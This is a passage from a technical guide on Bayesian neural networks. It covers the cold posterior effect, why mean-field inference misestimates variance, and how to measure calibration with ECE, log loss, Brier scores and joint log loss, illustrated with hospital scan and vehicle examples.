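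Noci and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. People had curated both datasets, yet T = 1 was close to the best temperature without augmentation. Noci and colleagues then used trained networks as artificial labellers and removed every image on which the labellers disagreed. The cold posterior effect appeared when they curated both the training and test images this way, but not when they curated only the training images.

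Curation can therefore produce the effect, but it probably doesn't explain the effect as first reported. A hospital that validates its network only on scans where its radiologists agreed may likewise find that a cold posterior works best, because the hospital has excluded the ambiguous cases. Those cases will appear in daily use, and a network that reports 99.9% confidence on scans like the ones above will wrongly predict a labeller's answer one time in ten.

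### A poor prior

Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for the ResNet from the usual Gaussian prior and found that a typical draw assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, whatever the images showed. This is an unreasonable belief to hold about an image classifier before seeing the data. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, which was stronger in larger networks.

Training on less data gives the prior more influence, so a bad prior should do more harm. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of the house numbers, without augmentation, and the benefit of cooling appeared and grew as the subset shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. The benefit also grew with smaller samples of an artificial problem in which a straight line separates two clusters of points. On that problem, the cold posterior produced a simpler boundary than the Bayes posterior, which suggests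 that the prior gave too much weight to complicated functions.

This is good evidence against Aitchison's theory, which implies the same best temperature for every subset. It is weaker evidence against the prior, because a faulty likelihood could produce the same pattern. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes a noise variance of 4 when it is really 1. The posterior variance is then 4/n instead of 1/n, so T = 0.25 would correct it, and the correction matters more when n is small. Noci and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Adlam, Snoek and Smith that overestimated noise can cause a cold posterior effect even when the posterior has an exact formula.

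The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results are also evidence against the claim that Gaussian priors are generally poor. Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well at T = 1, and that replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed prior raised accuracy on the film reviews only from 86.6% to 86.9%. Noci and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect has several causes and probably no single fix, which seems right.

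### More faithful to Bayes, less accurate on corrupted images

If the Bayes posterior is good, methods that approximate it more closely should give better predictions. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. For each method that needed less compute, they measured how often its top answer matched the reference's, and how accurate it was on ordinary test images and on copies with blur, noise and other corruptions.

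| Method | Same answer as the reference | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 94.0% (one run against the other two) | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampling | 91.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 83.4% | 71.0% |

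The deep ensemble came closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference did, and comparing the full probabilities gave the same order. A more elaborate form of stochastic-gradient sampling matched the reference on 92.7% of images, the most of any low-compute method, but was less accurate on corrupted images than the basic form.

On corrupted photographs, the reference did worse than any of the Bayesian methods that need less compute, and about as badly as a single network. Izmailov and colleagues think this is because each sampled network fits the training data less well than an ordinary trained one. Averaging hundreds of them makes up for this on familiar images but not on noisy ones. With strong noise added to handwritten digits, a single network sampled at T = 1 was right about 20% of the time, while an ordinary network was right almost 60% of the time. Lowering T to 0.001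 made the sampled network about as accurate as the ordinary one. They expect that lowering T would also help on the corrupted photographs but did not test it.

Those figures are for accuracy, and the calibration results on corrupted images were mixed. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the reference was underconfident, and the deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated. So an operator can't assume that a closer approximation to the Bayes posterior will give better calibrated probabilities. The reference was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. Given one CIFAR-10 image and one house number, it was less confident about the house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A specialised detector picked out the house number 99% of the time.

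### How mean-field inference gets the variance wrong in both directions

Mean-field variational inference can make the variance of a prediction too low or too high, as the earlier logit example showed. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance tends to be too high on inputs like the training data, which is why cooling can help.

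Consider a regression with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, where the noise and each weight's prior both have variance 1. In all ten training examples the two inputs are equal, either both 1 or both −1. The data therefore determine the sum w₁ + w₂ quite well but provide no information about the difference w₁ − w₂. The inverse of the posterior covariance matrix is

[11 10; 10 11]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The true variance of each weight is 11/21, or 0.52. The mean-field variance is one divided by the diagonal entry, 1/11 or 0.09, which is almost six times too small.

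For a new case with both inputs equal to 1, the prediction depends only on the sum of the weights. Its true variance, leaving out the noise, is 2/21, or 0.095, because the errors in the two weights almost cancel. The mean-field approximation treats these errors as independent, so it gives 2/11, or 0.18. For a case with inputs 1 and −1, the prediction depends on the difference between the weights, and the true variance is 2, but the approximation still gives 0.18.

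Adding weights increases the error on familiar inputs. The next table compares two weights with 1,024, using input vectors of the same length. Familiar inputs lie in the same direction as the training data, and unfamiliar ones lie at right angles to it. Since T multiplies every mean-field variance here, the last column shows the temperature that would correct the error.

| Weights | Input | True variance | Mean-field variance | Correcting temperature |
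|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Familiar | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Unfamiliar | 2 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1,024 | Familiar | 0.095 | 1.96 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | Unfamiliar | 2 | 1.96 | 1.02 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance on familiar inputs is nearly 2, the prior's value, as if the model had hardly learned anything. The prior and likelihood are both correct in this example, so the need for cooling comes entirely from the approximation.

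Odgers and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight, the mean-field approximation never underestimates the average predictive variance over the training inputs. They also prove that if it overestimates the posterior variance along one principal direction, it must underestimate the variance along another, because the ratios of mean-field to true variance along these directions average exactly 1. In an example with two weights, the ratios are 1.91 and 0.09.

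They then fitted regressions with 500 adjustable coefficients to several real datasets. The temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 on familiar test points. It was always higher on unfamiliar ones, and often above 1.

The evidence for neural networks is thinner. Odgers and colleagues trained two small networks on a sine curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals near the data than the one with 16. Izmailov and colleagues had earlier found mean-field predictions on CIFAR-10 to be more confident than the reference, although the theory suggests they should be less confident on familiar images. They had started the mean-field training from an ordinary trained network with small variances, which might explain the difference.

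### Seven methods and four priors

In November 2026, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared the explanations on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks had Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy or Student-t priors, which differ in how readily they allow very large weights. The experiments varied the temperature from 1 to 10⁻⁷, used no data augmentation, and ran every setting with three random seeds.

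The seven approximations were two mean-field methods, the linearised Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance, and four particle methods. The particle methods resemble deep ensembles but keep the networks from all becoming alike during training, two by pushing apart their weights and two by pushing apart their predictions.

The approximation mattered far more than the prior. For a given method and dataset, the results for the four priors mostly overlapped at every temperature. Lowering the temperature improved the mean-field methods a lot, as Odgers and colleagues would predict, though James Odgers and Vincent Fortuin worked on both papers. Even at their best temperatures, the mean-field methods did worse overall than the others. The particle methods did well at most temperatures, and those that separated the weights were the least sensitive to temperature.

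The prior could still be partly responsible, because the comparison kept each prior's scale fixed and tried only simple families that treat the weights as independent. Even so, the results suggest that an engineer with limited time should choose the approximation and the temperature before experimenting with these priors.

The Laplace approximation had a low log loss on all three datasets but a much worse ECE. A low log loss doesn't guarantee calibration, because log loss also rewards sharpness. If the sharper of the two scan-reading networks from the first section gave 0.7 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.1, its ECE would rise from zero to 0.10. Its log loss would be 0.444, still well below that of the calibrated network that gave every scan 0.45. The study attributes sudden jumps in the Laplace method's log loss and ECE at some temperatures to choosing its training settings by validation accuracy.

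Pitas and Arbel found a similar conflict between measures. They used a more detailed Laplace approximation on four image datasets and varied the likelihood weight. For Gaussian priors, this is equivalent to changing T and the prior variance together. The coldest posterior, in effect a single trained network, was almost always the most accurate. The posterior with the best log loss was colder than the Bayes posterior on some datasets and warmer on others. On every dataset except the clothing dataset, settings that improved the ECE reduced accuracy.

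### Why the width should stop mattering with enough data

In ordinary statistical models, none of this should make much difference once the sample is reasonably large. Suppose an analyst estimates an unknown mean from n measurements with noise variance 1, using a flat prior and a likelihood weight η. The predictive variance for the next measurement is

1 + 1/(ηn)

| Likelihood weight η | Predictive variance, n = 10 | Predictive variance, n = 1,000 |
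|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.0001 |

With 1,000 measurements, changing the weight a hundredfold alters the predictive variance by only 1%. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if η stays within any fixed range above zero, the averaged prediction becomes practically identical to the prediction from the single best-fitting parameter as the sample grows. The choice of η then barely affects predictions, even if the model is misspecified.

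The main condition is posterior concentration, meaning that nearly all the posterior probability gathers in a shrinking neighbourhood around one best parameter value as data accumulate. The fitted parameter must also approach this value, and parameters close to it must give similar predictions.

The theorem does not cover small samples, where the weight η can matter a great deal. If a coin with a 60% chance of heads lands tails on all five tosses, the best-fitting model gives heads no chance, and any posterior that keeps some width predicts better. McLatchie and colleagues also tried choosing η by cross-validation, which scores each observation using a model fitted to the others. In small simulated samples, the best-scoring η was usually either zero, which ignores the data, or infinite, which leaves the posterior no width. In larger samples, so many values predict equally well that there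 is little point in looking for the best one.

According to McLatchie and colleagues, Bayesian neural networks never meet these conditions because the data cannot identify a single best setting of the weights. The number of weights also matters. In a linear regression with d weights and a flat prior, the average predictive variance over the training inputs is 1 + d/(ηn). With 500 weights and 1,000 examples, this variance is 1.5 at η = 1 and 1.05 at η = 10, so the choice of η still matters. The 20-layer ResNet has more weights per example, with about 270,000 for 50,000 training images.

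McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the same insensitivity might hold under weaker conditions and could account for the cold posterior effect. The results with augmented images make this hard to believe, because lowering T from 1 to 0.1 cut the log loss by a quarter despite the large training set.

### What tuning the temperature establishes

An operator can avoid the dispute over causes by trying several temperatures and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. If the measure is log loss and the validation cases resemble those in deployment, a clear improvement is evidence of better probabilities on average, because exaggerated confidence doesn't improve log loss on average. Choosing the temperature by accuracy gives no such evidence, because accuracy depends only on the top answer. The temperature that maximises accuracy may make the probabilities worse, as Pitas and Arbel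 found.

The posterior temperature with the lowest log loss may still leave the network miscalibrated, as the Laplace results show. It is only the best of the temperatures tried, and part of its advantage may be due to chance. The operator still has to compare the network's probabilities with outcomes on data not used to choose the temperature, and may also have to correct them with an output temperature.

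A best temperature far below 1 also suggests that something is wrong with the likelihood, the prior or the approximation, but it doesn't show which. If the cause is a curated validation set, cooling will make the network overconfident once deployed. Where mean-field inference is the cause, cooling may correct predictions on familiar inputs but make predictions on unfamiliar ones worse.

In the regression with 1,024 weights, the 95% prediction intervals at T = 1 cover 99.9% of outcomes on familiar inputs and 95% on unfamiliar ones. An operator who tunes the temperature on familiar data will choose about 0.05, which brings coverage on those inputs to exactly 95% but reduces it to 76% on unfamiliar ones.

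## Measuring calibration on held-out data

If a network outputs only two or three distinct probabilities, it is easy to compare them with outcomes by counting how often the predictions at each probability come true. Most networks rarely output the same probability twice, which causes most of the difficulties in this section.

### From held-out scans to a reliability diagram

The hospital could check its scan-reading network in five steps:

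1. Set aside scans that nobody has used for training, for choosing a temperature or for picking one network over another. All the scans of one patient should go on the same side of the split.
2. Record the probabilities that the system will act on, the outcomes, and anything that might define a subgroup, such as image quality.
3. Sort the scans into bins by stated probability, and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the mean stated probability. This plot is a reliability diagram. A calibrated network's points lie close to the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it.
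4. Compute summary scores, such as the ECE and the log loss.
5. Work out how much the diagram and the scores could vary by chance.

If the system averages several networks, the hospital should record the average and not the separate predictions, because averaging calibrated networks doesn't generally give a calibrated result (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*).

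Suppose the hospital holds out 1,000 scans, each from a different patient, and gets these results.

| Stated probability | Scans | Mean stated | Share right | Gap | Standard error | Scans/1,000 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.0005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.0050 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.0120 |
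| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.0180 |

The binned ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.038. As a formula, with n_k of the n cases in bin k,

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |share right in bin k − mean stated probability in bin k|

The standard error of a share s among n_k scans is √(s(1 − s)/n_k). In the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the gap of 0.05 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap in the top bin is smaller but is about three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence of overconfidence.

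The standard error of the mean log loss is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n. To compare two networks, the hospital should apply this formula to the difference in loss on each scan, since both networks probably have high losses on the same scans. For other scores it can use the bootstrap, resampling whole patients if some have several scans. The bootstrap works less well for the ECE because resampling adds noise, which tends to raise the score.

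The top bin is also too wide for this hospital. If the system files only answers above 0.99, those answers need their own bin, because the table mixes them with answers at 0.91.

### The score depends on the bins

Pavlovic computes the ECE by hand for nine pictures, six of which a classifier labels correctly. With five bins of equal width, the ECE is 0.104. Grouping the same nine predictions differently changes it a lot.

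| Grouping | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.049 |
| Five bins of equal width | 0.104 |
| Ten bins of equal width | 0.176 |
| Three bins of three pictures each | 0.244 |
| Every picture by itself | 0.409 |

One of the predictions is exactly 0.70, which is a bin edge in the ten-bin version. Moving it from the bin below that edge to the bin above raises the ECE from 0.176 to 0.236.

Nine pictures are far too few for a real test, but the problem persists with thousands. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) saved versions of a small image classifier throughout its training on CIFAR-100 and compared them on 5,000 test images. The choice between 5 bins and 2,000 determined whether the more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated.

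Sometimes the problem is the ECE itself rather than the bins. A tiny change in the forecasts can make it jump between 0 and about 1/2, as the earlier umbrella example showed. In Gopalan and Hu's version, two cases, a and b, are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. Predicting 1/2 for both gives an ECE of 0. Predicting 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b gives an ECE of 0.499, even though both predictions are slightly closer to the outcomes and the log loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.691.

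Binning can hide this jump or preserve it. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin edge at 1/2 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.499.

### What a perfectly calibrated network would score

The ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. On the hospital's 1,000 scans, a perfectly calibrated network with the same stated probabilities would have an average ECE of about 0.016. On 100 scans, the average would be about 0.05, which is more than the 0.038 the hospital measured. An ECE therefore means little without its sample size. The hospital can estimate this baseline by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the network's stated probabilities and averaging the resulting ECEs.

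More bins increase the bias. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, study the squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps. They calculate that if a calibrated network's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the binned estimate with K bins and n cases averages about K/(6n). For 15 bins and 1,000 cases this is 0.0025, the same as if every probability were wrong by 5 percentage points.

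Too few bins can hide miscalibration. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent calibration error. But with limited data, once the bins are narrow enough to separate the errors, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio of a test for miscalibration.

The upward bias also gives forecasters a reason to be vague. Suppose the daily chance of rain is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over 1,000 days, and a forecaster knows it exactly. If she reports it honestly, her ECE with 100 bins will be about 0.10, because each bin contains only ten days. If she says 50% every day, all the forecasts fall in one bin and her ECE will be about 0.01. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that several other calibration measures can also favour misreporting in finite samples.

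Lu and colleagues propose squaring the total error in each bin instead of taking its absolute value, preferably with the same number of cases in every bin. Chance variation then adds the same expected amount whatever the forecaster reports, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. The number of bins made little difference to how this measure ranked networks. However, for a calibrated network, the measure's expected value is a kind of squared prediction error divided by the number of cases. Its steadier rankings therefore largely reflect overall quality, which an operator can measure more directly.

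### Errors that cancel

A bin can contribute nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE) even when every probability in it is wrong by six points. This happens if half the answers in the bin have a stated probability of 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, and the other half have a stated probability of 0.98 and are right 92% of the time. The mean stated probability and the share of right answers are then both 0.95.

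Errors can also cancel between groups of cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives an example of a model whose reliability diagram for all the data lies close to the diagonal, even though the model was underconfident by 0.05 on choices among three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on choices among eleven or more. Computing the ECE for each group and averaging the results with equal weight stops a large group from hiding miscalibration in a small one.

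Errors that cancel within a bin do the most harm when they occur in high-stakes cases. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) proves that if the harm from an error varies among the cases in a bin, a forecast can have zero average error in every bin and still cause a net loss.

With more than two classes, the usual ECE measures calibration only for the top answer. Suppose a network gives each of 100 scans a probability of 0.7 for "healthy", 0.2 for "infection" and 0.1 for "tumour", and 70 are healthy, 10 show an infection and 20 show a tumour. The ECE is zero, but tumours are twice as common as the network predicts. Classwise calibration compares the predicted probability with the observed frequency for each class. Here the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.067. Averaging over hundreds of classes could hide a serious error in one of them, so the hospital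 should check the tumour class separately.

Full multiclass calibration is stricter still and requires the outcomes to match the whole list of probabilities. It is hard to test by binning because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of classes.

### Why no method works for every network

A better estimator can't remove these problems entirely. Suppose a network's probabilities vary slightly but are all very close to 0.5, and half the outcomes are positive. If each outcome is a coin toss, the network is almost perfectly calibrated. If the last digits of the stated probability determine the outcome, as in the two-case example, the true frequency at each stated probability is 0 or 1, and the squared ECE is about 1/4. When no probability occurs twice in the sample, the data look the same either way, so any estimate must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of the two situations.

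Chatterjee and Barber state this as a theorem. If a network's possible outputs fill some interval around c, then for any estimator and any sample size there are populations on which its average error is at least c(1 − c)/2, or arbitrarily close to it. An estimator can still converge to the right answer for a particular network, but without further assumptions we can't know how many cases it needs. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 proof that it is not enough to assume the true frequency varies continuously with the stated probability.

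One sufficient assumption is that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, which is reasonable for many classifiers but impossible to verify from a finite sample. Ciosek and colleagues also show how to avoid such assumptions by adding a little random noise to the network's outputs. The noise guarantees that the true frequency varies smoothly, which lets them compute an upper limit on the calibration error. It hardly affected how well three test classifiers separated their classes. But the method needs about ten million cases to guarantee a limit within 0.01 or 0.02 of the true error. The noise also typically moves an output by about two percentage points, which is too much for a hospital with a threshold of 0.99.

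Ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three of the four artificial problems. It failed completely on the fourth, where its error didn't shrink as the sample grew.

### Alternatives to equal-width bins

The easiest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases. Modern networks often output high probabilities, so bins of equal width leave most cases in the last one or two and very few in the others. Pavlovic cites Roelofs and colleagues, who found that equal-mass bins reduce the bias.

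A debiased estimate subtracts from each bin's squared gap the amount expected from chance. In Kumar, Liang and Ma's 2019 version, this amount is s(1 − s)/(n_k − 1), where n_k is the number of cases in the bin and s is the share of right answers. For the hospital's scans, the correction lowers the squared ECE from 0.0016 to 0.0007, and its square root, the typical gap, from 0.040 to 0.027. It removes most of the noise but does not correct for cancellation within bins.

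Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins by using cross-validation. They fit a recalibration model to four fifths of the held-out cases and use it to judge whether each probability in the remaining fifth is too high or too low. The ECE estimate is then the average of

d × (y − p)

where d is 1 if the recalibration model would raise the probability p and −1 if it would lower it, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the hospital's answers at 0.97, of which 94% are right, a model that lowers the probability gives 0.94 × (−0.03) + 0.06 × 0.97 = 0.03, the correct gap. It doesn't matter how far the model lowers it. A model that moves a probability in the wrong direction makes the estimate too low, so on average the method never exceeds the true ECE. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

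Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 two-class models, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true ECE. Most methods that fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated the ECE in 69 to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13 to 34% of trials, and the default version's estimate was typically 84% of the true ECE. An ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE. The ordinary ECE usually errs high and V-ECE usually errs low, so reporting both gives a rough range. With more than two classes, V-ECE was clearly the best of the five methods tested, though its estimate was only about 70% of the true error.

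The smooth calibration error deals with the sudden jump in the two-case example. It is the largest value of

|E[w(p)(y − p)]|

over all weighting functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. If w could jump freely, the result would be the ECE. The slope limit means that nearby probabilities get nearly the same weight, so the errors on the two cases almost cancel and the smooth error is only about 0.0005. Gopalan and Hu prove that a small change in the predictions can never change this measure much. The price is that it may overlook errors that matter to someone with a sharp threshold, like the umbrella carrier in the earlier example who was wrong every day.

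Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE sorts the cases by stated probability and compares neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours have almost the same stated probability. If the network is calibrated at that probability, their errors are independent and average zero, so the products of their errors also average zero. If the network is overconfident by 0.1, both errors average −0.1 and the products average 0.01, which is the squared gap. The measure therefore estimates the squared ECE without bins. Its average never exceeds the true value and falls short by at most (1 + V)/n, where V is the total amount by which the calibration gap rises and falls as the stated probability goes from 0 to 1.

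On samples of Amazon reviews, rankECE was closer than the binned estimates to the reference value for four sentiment classifiers, but it can be very noisy when miscalibration is mild. For the hospital's 1,000 scans, its standard error would be about 0.0036, more than twice the squared ECE of 0.0016, so it probably wouldn't detect the network's overconfidence. Comparing the network's mean stated probability (88.9%) with its accuracy (85.1%) does detect it, because the two differ by about four standard errors. This comparison works better for a network that is slightly overconfident everywhere, while rankECE is best suited to large samples in which the miscalibration changes direction often.

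### The Brier score and the parts of a score

Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, because they score each case separately. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². If the true chance is q, its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected Brier score is lowest when the forecast probability equals the true probability, so the Brier score is proper, like log loss. Unlike log loss, it never exceeds 1. This limit keeps a few bad cases from dominating the average, but it also means that forecasts of 99% and 99.99% get nearly the same score. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, while their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2.

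When the forecasts take only a few values, the average can be split up. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation of

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where w_k is the share of cases given the probability p_k, q_k is how often the event happens among them, and ȳ is its overall frequency. The three terms are the reliability, the resolution and the uncertainty. For the calibrated network that gave 0.8 and 0.1 to two groups of 50 scans, they are 0, 0.1225 and 0.2475, so the Brier score is 0.125. The network that gave every scan 0.45 has no resolution and scores 0.2475.

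Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use a different split, which works for any proper score and separates the errors by what could fix them. For the Brier score it is

E(p − c)² + E(c − q)² + E[q(1 − q)]

Here q is the true chance of the outcome given everything in the input, and c is how often the outcome occurs among all cases with the same stated probability. The terms measure miscalibration, the grouping loss from the earlier section, and the uncertainty that no model using the same inputs could remove.

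Suppose a network assigns a 0.9 probability of disease to 50 scans, 40 of which show disease, and a 0.1 probability to another 50, 5 of which show disease. The first 50 consist of 25 scans with a true chance of disease of 0.95 and 25 with a true chance of 0.65.

| Part | Brier score | Log loss | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.005 | 0.022 | Correcting the stated probabilities |
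| Grouping | 0.011 | 0.039 | A network that extracts more from each scan |
| Irreducible | 0.114 | 0.374 | More information, such as a blood test |
| Total | 0.130 | 0.435 | |

Correcting the probabilities would remove only about 4% of the Brier score here. In practice, the hospital can't measure the grouping part from stated probabilities and outcomes alone. It needs a second, stronger model to estimate q from the scans, and the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that model.

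### When the measures disagree

Two networks each produce an answer for each of 10,000 scans. Network A assigns every answer a confidence of 0.95, and 9,300 are correct. Network B assigns 0.95 to 9,900 answers, of which 9,405 (exactly 95%) are correct, and 0.999999 to the other 100, of which only half are correct. As before, a wrong answer costs the hospital 100 and a check by the doctor costs 1, so the system files only answers with confidence above 0.99.

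| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Log loss | 0.257 | 0.266 |
| Cost per scan | 1.00 | 1.49 |

Network B is more accurate and has the better ECE and Brier score, but it costs the hospital about 50% more. The system files B's 100 extremely confident answers, and 50 of them are wrong. The ECE gives those 100 answers a weight of only 1%, but log loss penalises each of the 50 mistakes by 13.8.

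Log loss ranks A and B correctly here partly by luck. If B had output 0.9999 on those 100 scans, its log loss would be 0.243, lower than A's, but the hospital would lose just as much. If the loss from a wrong answer were only 2, the system would file everything and B would be the better choice. Only regret at the operator's own threshold accounts for these losses.

Ciosek and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation study by Dieye, Russolillo and Niang, which concluded that log loss and the Brier score are better guides to calibration than a binned ECE. That may well be true when the networks being compared are about equally sharp. Otherwise, one network may score better only because its predictions are sharper.

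### What to report

No single number is enough, but a short set of measures covers most of the gaps.

| Measure | What it shows | What it could miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram with counts and error bars | Where the network is overconfident or underconfident | Errors that cancel within a bin or between groups |
| Equal-mass ECE, beside the score of a calibrated network | The average size of the gap | Lack of sharpness; rare but extreme errors |
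| Log loss | Overall quality, including very confident mistakes | Whether the loss comes from miscalibration |
| Brier score and its parts | How much recalibration could help | The difference between 99% and 99.99% |
| Regret at the operator's threshold | The cost of trusting the probabilities in this decision | Errors that would matter to other users |

The hospital should use the same held-out scans and the same number of bins for every network it compares. It should also repeat the measurements for blurred scans, for each class that matters and for any other group it can identify. Small groups will give noisy results. With 50 scans, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the hospital may have to collect more scans from the groups it worries about most.

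## Testing whether the model knows what it does not know

The measures in the last section concern one outcome at a time, so they can't separate randomness in the outcome from gaps in what the model has learned. The distinction matters to an operator who runs many copies of a system, because one such gap can make every copy fail together. It also matters to anyone who can learn from early results before committing to the rest of a deployment.

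### Two coins

Suppose one coin is fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance, and nobody has looked at it. The right probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both coins, so the log loss is 0.693 however they land. But the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1024 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same pair of coins to explain why this matters for decisions. A player makes ten tosses, choosing either coin each time, and wins 1 for each head. Tossing only the fair coin wins 5 on average. Tossing the unknown coin first, then keeping it if it lands heads and switching to the fair coin if it lands tails, wins 7.25 on average. A model that outputs only "1/2" for each coin gives the player no reason to toss the unknown coin first.

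Ordinary log loss rewards a model for taking its ignorance into account. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that, from a Bayesian point of view, the predictive distribution, which combines randomness and ignorance, has the lowest expected log loss. However, the score depends only on total uncertainty, so it can't show how much of that uncertainty is ignorance.

### A hundred vans on ice

Suppose a company has 100 identical driverless vans that have never driven on ice, and each has a 1% chance of failing on the first icy day. The failures might be independent, caused by something like a random patch of black ice. Or there might be a 1% chance that the software cannot handle ice at all, in which case every van will fail.

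| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given van fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of more than five failures | 0.05% | 1% |
| Average failures if one van goes first and the rest stay home if it fails | About 0.99 | 0.01 |

A company with five recovery trucks is about 20 times as likely to run out of them if the vans share a flaw. But a shared flaw is much easier to guard against, because one trial run reveals it. If failures are independent, testing one van gives no information about the others.

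The hospital's rule for filing scans needs only a probability for each scan, because the total loss is the sum of the losses on individual scans. Predictions about several cases together are necessary when the loss depends on how many go wrong at once, or when early outcomes can change later decisions.

### Joint log loss

A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of outcomes for several inputs. With τ inputs, the joint log loss (the joint score from the section on the posterior's width) is

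−log p̂(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ)

where p̂ is the model's joint prediction and the y's are the outcomes that occurred. A Bayesian network calculates it by multiplying the probabilities within each setting of the weights and then averaging:

p̂(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ) = ∫ p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, w) p(w | D) dw

An ensemble's probability for a series of outcomes depends on whether we multiply the probabilities within each network before averaging across networks, or average first. Suppose one network gives a coin a 0.9 probability of landing heads and another gives it 0.1. Multiplying first gives a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 for heads on two tosses. Averaging first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which ignores the networks' disagreement.

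Joint log loss also equals the sum of the ordinary log losses when the model predicts the outcomes one at a time and its forecast is updated after each. If the unknown coin has two heads, a model with the correct joint forecast has a loss of 0.693 on the first toss and zero afterwards. A model that treats the coin as fair has a loss of 0.693 on every toss, or 6.93 over ten tosses. For the vans with a possible shared flaw, the expected joint log loss is 0.056 for the correct forecast and 5.6 for a forecast of independent failures, although both forecasts give each van the same probability of failure.

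### What the theorems guarantee

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, prove that good joint predictions lead to good decisions. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the action and τ outcomes. If someone chooses the action that looks best under the model's joint prediction, the expected reward falls short of the best achievable by at most

√(2κ)

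where κ is the model's expected joint log loss minus that of the exact Bayesian prediction. If κ is 0.005, the shortfall is at most 0.1. Above 0.5, the theorem guarantees nothing. It also assumes that the data really come from the prior and likelihood behind the exact prediction, so it offers no protection against a misspecified model.

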